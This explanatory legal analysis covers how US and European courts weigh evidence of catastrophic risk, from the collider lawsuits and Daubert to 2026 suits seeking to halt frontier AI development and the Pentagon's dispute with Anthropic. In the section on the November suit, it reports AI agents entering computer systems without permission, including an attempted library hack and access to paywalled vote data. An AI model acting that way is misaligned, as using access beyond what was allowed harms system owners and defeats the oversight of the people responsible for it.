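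In *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012), the Ninth Circuit accepted the revised assessment. Quoting *Baltimore Gas*, the judges said that courts should be "at [their] most deferential" on technical questions, and that an agency may rely on its own qualified experts even if a judge finds the other side more persuasive. The facility had by then been open for three years (Wampler, 2012, *Federal appeals court upholds LLNL center*). In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), a similar case over a redevelopment site in San Diego, the same court ruled for the Navy, holding that it had to consider terrorism and had done so adequately.

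Courts are now less likely to demand such studies. Congress limited NEPA in 2023 to "reasonably foreseeable" effects, and in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how far a study should go. NEPA covers only federal actions, so it doesn't apply when a company releases a model that needs no federal approval.

### Can a private person stop an activity by predicting catastrophe?

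In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt the Large Hadron Collider. The collider, near Geneva, smashes particles together at very high energies. Wagner and Sancho feared it would create tiny black holes that could swallow the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the planet into more strangelets. CERN, the European organisation that runs the collider, replied that cosmic rays had produced far more energetic collisions on Earth for billions of years without destroying it.

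The court never weighed that evidence. As Tan explains on a law review's blog, the plaintiffs argued that the National Environmental Policy Act required the US government to study the danger. Judge Helen Gillmor found that the government had paid only $531 million of an estimated $8 billion cost and had no vote at CERN. She concluded that its role wasn't a "major federal action" and that she therefore had no jurisdiction. She also refused to consider the EU's precautionary principle, which isn't part of American law.

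The Ninth Circuit dismissed Wagner's appeal in August 2010, partly because he lacked *standing*. To have standing in a US federal court, a person must show a real or sufficiently threatened injury of their own, a causal link to the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that a ruling would help. The Atlantic Legal Foundation, which filed a brief against Wagner for a group of physicists, describes this test in *But the World Might Explode*. The judges found no credible threat of harm and wrote that "speculative fear of future harm does not constitute an injury in fact" (Zyga (2010), in *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*). They added that the US government didn't control CERN, so the lack of an American study could not cause the Earth's destruction.

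A threatened injury can be enough to sue over, even when the odds for any one person are low. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let an environmental group challenge a rule on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The added lifetime risk of skin cancer was only about one in 200,000 per person, which meant two to four cases among the group's nearly half a million members. The following year the Supreme Court let Massachusetts sue over climate change, describing the risk of catastrophic harm as remote but real. It gave some weight to the plaintiff being a state. The Court has since said that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" or that there must be a "substantial risk" of it.

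Wagner's difficulty was therefore that he could not show a credible way for the harm to happen, more than that the harm was improbable. Somebody suing over an AI-enabled epidemic would have better evidence than he did. The methyl bromide case might not help them much, though, because a small risk spread over half a million people will almost certainly injure a few of them, while an epidemic with a 0.3% annual chance will probably injure nobody that year, even if its expected death toll is much larger.

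Plaintiffs also do better when they challenge a particular decision. The Foundation on Economic Trends had stopped the Berkeley experiment, but in December 1986 it lost a case about how EPA regulated engineered pesticides in general because it couldn't show standing (Environmental Law Reporter).

European courts also ruled against the collider's critics. The European Court of Human Rights refused to order a halt, Tan reports. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected another complaint in 2010, and held that the complainant had to explain how the experiments might cause the feared disaster, however large it would be.

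A person with standing still has to persuade a judge to stop the activity before trial. In *Heckler*, the D.C. Circuit treated the lack of a proper environmental study as an irreparable injury in itself. Since *Winter v. NRDC*, a 2008 Supreme Court decision about naval sonar, plaintiffs have had to show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Read literally, that requirement would block an injunction against a 1% chance of a disaster, however many people it might kill.

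### Experts who share an interest

If a court did consider the science, it would have to decide which experts to believe. MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole* describes a study of this problem by Eric Johnson, a law professor at the University of North Dakota. Johnson argues that experts on both sides had a personal stake, because an order to stop the collider would have threatened the careers of most particle physicists, while those who believed the warnings feared for their lives.

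Comparing costs and benefits doesn't help a judge decide a case about a risk of destroying the Earth. If the Earth's value is infinite, any risk is too high. But American injury law doesn't treat death itself as a harm that a court can compensate, so the instant death of everybody might count as no loss.

Johnson suggests that the judge examine how the experts reached their conclusion. The theory might be wrong, and CERN's safety arguments had changed several times in about ten years. Someone could have made a mistake, as American scientists did in 1954 when they expected a nuclear test to yield 5 megatons and it yielded 15. The physicists might also have made one another complacent. Johnson objects that CERN had a panel of five employees assess its safety, and says a drug company that did this would cause a scandal.

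A little arithmetic shows why such questions matter. The overall chance of disaster is

(chance the safety argument is sound × chance of disaster if it is) + (chance it is flawed × chance of disaster if it is flawed)

Suppose the argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that it has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious error, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is one in 10,000. The overall chance is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the official figure. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility of error, so refining the physics further would hardly change it.

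Johnson's questions suit a judge because it is easier to find out who paid an expert than whether a black hole would evaporate. But even with the answers, the judge still wouldn't know how far to discount the expert's opinion, and people in every specialised field share some interests. A safety argument may also change because reviewers are finding and fixing its weak points. CERN's cosmic-ray argument was persuasive partly because it relied on events that had already happened many times. Nothing comparable exists for AI, and AI developers also do much of the safety assessment of their own systems.

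### The Daubert test

American federal judges also decide whether a jury may hear an expert at all. The test comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which families blamed a morning-sickness drug, Bendectin, for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told judges to check that an expert's method is reliable and relevant to the case, and suggested asking:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
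- whether other scientists have reviewed and published it
- how often it gives wrong answers, and what standards govern its use
- whether the field generally accepts it

Judges can adapt this list to the case. Since December 2023, the federal rules have explicitly required the side offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the requirements. The Supreme Court held in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) that a judge may also exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data.

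A court would probably admit an expert's description of the Active Site trial, because the trial had a control group, a registered outcome and a stated margin of error. It might exclude a prediction of an epidemic based on the trial under *Joiner*. Forecasts of rare disasters are the most likely to be excluded, because they cannot be tested and have no known error rate. However, a judge might accept a structured elicitation as a recognised method.

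When the Bendectin case returned to the Ninth Circuit, the judges held in 1995 that the families' statistics had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects. With a doubling, half of the cases among exposed children would have occurred anyway, so the drug would be a more likely cause than not only above that point. The same reasoning fits uplift. If a model multiplies attackers' success rate by U and never hinders anyone, the chance that a given successful attack would have failed without it is

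1 − 1/U

The trial's pooled estimate of 1.42 gives a 30% probability of causation, which is too low for an ordinary civil claim. The 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues measured on computer tasks gives 76%, but a lawyer would have to persuade the judge that answering questions on a screen resembles carrying out an attack.

*Daubert* governs evidence at trial and doesn't apply directly when a court reviews an agency's decision. In *Ethyl*, the court let EPA rely on connections that were "suspected, but not completely substantiated". Under *Joiner*, a judge can keep similar evidence from a jury. The same laboratory experiment could therefore support a regulation but be excluded from a victim's lawsuit for damages.

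### Where the cases agree and conflict

Agencies mostly lost these cases because they had skipped part of the analysis. OSHA hadn't shown a significant risk, NIH had barely considered the spread of the bacteria, and the NRC had refused to study terrorism. When an agency later completed the analysis, it usually reached the same conclusion and won. A government that wants to restrict an AI model on indirect evidence would therefore be wise to commission a careful assessment first and answer the strongest objections in writing. This would protect its decision in court, though the decision could still be wrong.

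The cases conflict over whether a larger possible harm can make up for a lower probability. It can under *Ethyl* and *Reserve Mining*, where a regulator or the government wanted to act. A private plaintiff has to show a substantial risk to get into court and probable harm to get a preliminary injunction, and neither requirement clearly becomes easier to meet as the possible death toll rises. This is partly because Congress had given EPA the job of weighing such risks, while courts worry about letting anyone who alleges a frightening risk stop someone else's work. As a result, people have little recourse if the regulator does nothing.

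The cases also differ in how they treat other sources of the same danger. The additive makers in *Ethyl* wanted EPA to show that lead from cars was dangerous on its own, but the court replied that EPA could consider it together with lead from food and paint. Otherwise each source could escape regulation because of the others. In the Livermore case, the department successfully argued that other laboratories already offered thieves the same opportunities. An AI developer would prefer the Livermore approach, and California's SB 53 partly adopts it by excluding information that people could find without AI. Under the *Ethyl* approach, a regulator could restrict a model that contributed only modestly to a danger that also came from textbooks, laboratory suppliers and other companies' models.

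## What have courts made of evidence about AI risk?

American courts have decided almost nothing about catastrophic AI risk. Since June 2026, three sets of plaintiffs have asked judges to halt or restrict the development of new models. One request was still pending in mid-November, and the other cases were only weeks old. The main rulings that treat an AI model as a security risk come from a fourth dispute, over military contracts, and concern the supplier's control of the model. Published accounts of these four disputes do not mention any judge weighing an uplift study, a capability test or a company's decision that a model had reached a threshold.

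Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, brought the earliest of the three suits, against OpenAI. Eight other states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separately but coordinated their suits and use the same lawyers. The table draws mainly on Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

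| Dispute | Order sought | Position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Florida against OpenAI | No new models without independent safeguards; no use of ChatGPT by minors in Florida | Request pending |
| Eight states against OpenAI | Financial penalties; no self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values | Filed 14 October |
| Four non-profits against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | No further development of the most advanced models | Filed 12 November |
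| Anthropic against the Pentagon | Cancellation of its designation as a supply-chain risk | One court upheld a designation; another ruled against a parallel one |

### The November suit against five developers

The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued in San Francisco to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can use it to enforce other laws, and these groups allege a public nuisance, meaning an activity that harms a community's health or interferes with its use of property, which here includes computer systems. A judge can issue an order against a company that only proposes to break the law, so the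 groups don't have to wait for another incident.

Suing in a state court makes it easier to get a hearing. The collider's critics lost in federal court partly because they lacked standing, but federal standing rules don't bind California's courts. Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with harms the models could cause. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar loss from a doctors' association whose staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy. A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected much the same argument from doctors' groups opposed to an abortion drug. The AI companies can still argue that these groups would have campaigned about AI anyway, or that they spent the money preparing to sue, which wouldn't count as a loss under the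 law.

The complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups opens with incidents, including the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents, an attempt to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico, and Claude's access to vote-count data that the state of Georgia kept behind a paywall. The groups also cite reports that several companies were investigating thousands of similar events.

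The groups then cite the companies' own statements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Elon Musk of SpaceX has spoken of "civilization destruction". Google DeepMind published a paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was much milder, acknowledging "safety concerns" about cybersecurity, biological misuse and human control. The groups also cite an amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus, dated two days before they sued. By their account, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover.

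No court has made findings on any of this. The companies have acknowledged some of the incidents, so they may not dispute those facts. But an event "under investigation" is not yet a confirmed attack, and the companies will presumably contest the allegation that they have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm. If they ask for an early dismissal, the judge will assume the facts in the complaint are true and consider only whether those facts could justify an order. The suit could therefore survive that stage without a finding that the models are dangerous.

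Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other four companies did not immediately respond to reporters. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving the complaint to respond, so the first formal answers may not be due until mid-December.

### What a developer's warnings can prove

A company usually can't use the hearsay rule to keep its own statements out of court, so its warnings are convenient evidence, most useful for showing that it knew about a danger. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a public nuisance ruling against three paint companies because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was hazardous. An AI developer that has published warnings about biological weapons would find it hard to argue that it didn't know about the risk.

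Florida also argues that OpenAI should have known what damage its chatbot would cause, according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat even unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable, and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

However, lead paint was already in people's homes, and nobody had to predict whether it would poison children. A warning about AI can show that a company foresaw a harm without showing that the harm is likely. Amodei's 25% estimate covers AI from all developers, with no end date. If that risk were spread evenly over 20 years, it would come to about 1.4% a year, and only part of it would come from Anthropic's models. The estimate is also his personal opinion, not the result of a structured expert elicitation.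 Even a judge who believed he was sincere might have no way to tell whether he was right.

Some of the statements are also old. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He and others founded OpenAI ten months later, so the company can argue that he wasn't speaking for it.

Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence than an old blog post, because a company can be sued for misleading investors and its lawyers check the wording. But a warning that insurers couldn't cover the loss describes how bad a catastrophe might be without giving its probability. Prospectuses also routinely list remote risks, since a clear warning helps to protect the company if its shares later fall and investors sue.

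Documents about a particular model would be more useful to a plaintiff. Anthropic wrote in June that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. That is close to an admission that the model has a dangerous ability, although Anthropic could answer that its customers get the model with safeguards.

A company's statement that it "cannot rule out" an ability, as OpenAI said of Astra in August, is much weaker evidence in court, where the plaintiff has the burden of proof. Suppose OpenAI had thought there was a 10% chance that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Its precautions could have been sensible, but a plaintiff who had to prove that Astra had probably reached it would have failed.

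Lawsuits like these may also make companies less willing to publish warnings. American judges generally don't let a plaintiff use a repair made after an accident to prove that the owner was at fault, partly because owners might otherwise avoid making repairs. There is no equivalent rule to prevent a plaintiff from using a company's frank risk assessment against it.

### How the companies could answer

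The strongest answer to the November suit is probably that the order it seeks goes far beyond the evidence. The incidents show that AI agents got into systems they had no permission to enter. A judge who accepted them all could order the companies to contain their agents better and report intrusions quickly, without stopping all work on new models. Google, Meta and SpaceX can also object to being grouped with OpenAI and Anthropic, because the incidents at the start of the complaint involved models from those two companies.

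The evidence for a catastrophe, as opposed to more intrusions, is mainly prediction. Judges have traditionally blocked a future nuisance only if they thought it very likely, and even Amodei's estimate falls well short of that. Lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could sue before a disaster. The groups' best reply is that the nuisance has already begun with the intrusions, and that the court should stop it from getting worse. This makes the case easier to bring, but the remedy would probably be limited to intrusions.

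The companies can also argue that a county judge shouldn't decide whether the country develops advanced AI. California courts sometimes decline claims under the Unfair Competition Law that would draw them into complex economic policy. The companies can add that the state has already chosen its approach, since its governor vetoed SB 1047 and then signed SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure. This second argument may be weak, because the California Supreme Court held in 1999 that another law defeats an unfair competition claim only if it clearly permits the conduct or bars the claim, and SB 53 doesn't obviously do either.

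An order might not reduce the risk much either, because developers outside the suit, including Chinese ones, could carry on. OpenAI made a related argument after Florida asked a state court for a temporary injunction on 28 September. In its motion, Florida wrote that OpenAI and Altman had "publicly endorsed" such an order (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*) and added, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company", and had already paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

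Pusateri's reply reasonably answers the claim of endorsement, because a company can want a rule for everyone and still object to one that binds only itself. The non-profits' suit partly avoids this objection by naming five companies. OpenAI's pause makes an urgent order seem less necessary, but it also suggests that OpenAI thought it unsafe to continue. Pusateri's statement would not prevent the company from resuming before a judge rules.

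Florida has some advantages over the non-profits. A state enforcing its own consumer law doesn't have to show that it lost money or property, and much of Florida's case concerns harm that the state says ChatGPT's users have already suffered. However, Florida might win without a ruling on catastrophic risk. Its motion also asks the court to restrict data collection from children under 13 and to stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations, and a judge could grant those requests without considering what future models might do.

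The early dispute in Florida was about procedure. OpenAI moved the case to federal court because the complaint mentions a federal law on children's privacy, and the state asked the judge to send it back, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida filed its September motion in state court.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic's control of Claude

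The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms. Anthropic did not allow the military to use Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans", while Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic refused his terms on 26 February 2026, he determined on 3 March that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March his department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

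Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for its view that keeping Claude in its systems presented a national-security risk covered by the law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

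The 2018 law behind the September ruling defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that somebody may sabotage or manipulate a product to spy on its users, disrupt it or control how it works. Judges may overturn a designation that lacks substantial support in the department's record or in classified evidence. The majority therefore had to decide only whether the record gave the department good enough grounds for its prediction, not whether Anthropic would probably interfere with Claude.

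Courts often defer to the government's predictions about national security. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, giving substantial weight to the government's judgement about what China might do with users' data. Officials who suspended an AI model for security reasons might receive similar deference. The D.C. Circuit would also hear appeals over emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act. But a Commerce Secretary who restricts a civilian product may get less deference than a military department choosing its own software.

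The September ruling concerned the alleged danger that Anthropic might interfere with the military's use of Claude, not the model's catastrophic capabilities. That danger would be just as great if Claude knew nothing about pathogens or hacking. Safeguards could make it look worse, because a company that can block a terrorist's request can also block a soldier's. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the designation restricts use by the military and by contractors working for the Pentagon. This is narrower than a ban, and a customer needs less reason to stop using a product than a regulator needs to ban it for everyone.

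The August ruling depended on the government's motive. An official with good evidence of a risk may still lose in court if the real reason for an order was to punish a company for what it said. The government can usually defend itself by showing that it would have issued the same order even without that motive. Anthropic had also argued in the D.C. Circuit that the designation was unconstitutional, and it lost there, so the difference between the two laws may not fully explain the different results.

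A developer facing an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could try the same argument, especially if it had publicly criticised the administration. The judge would then examine why the official acted and could block the order without deciding whether the model was dangerous.
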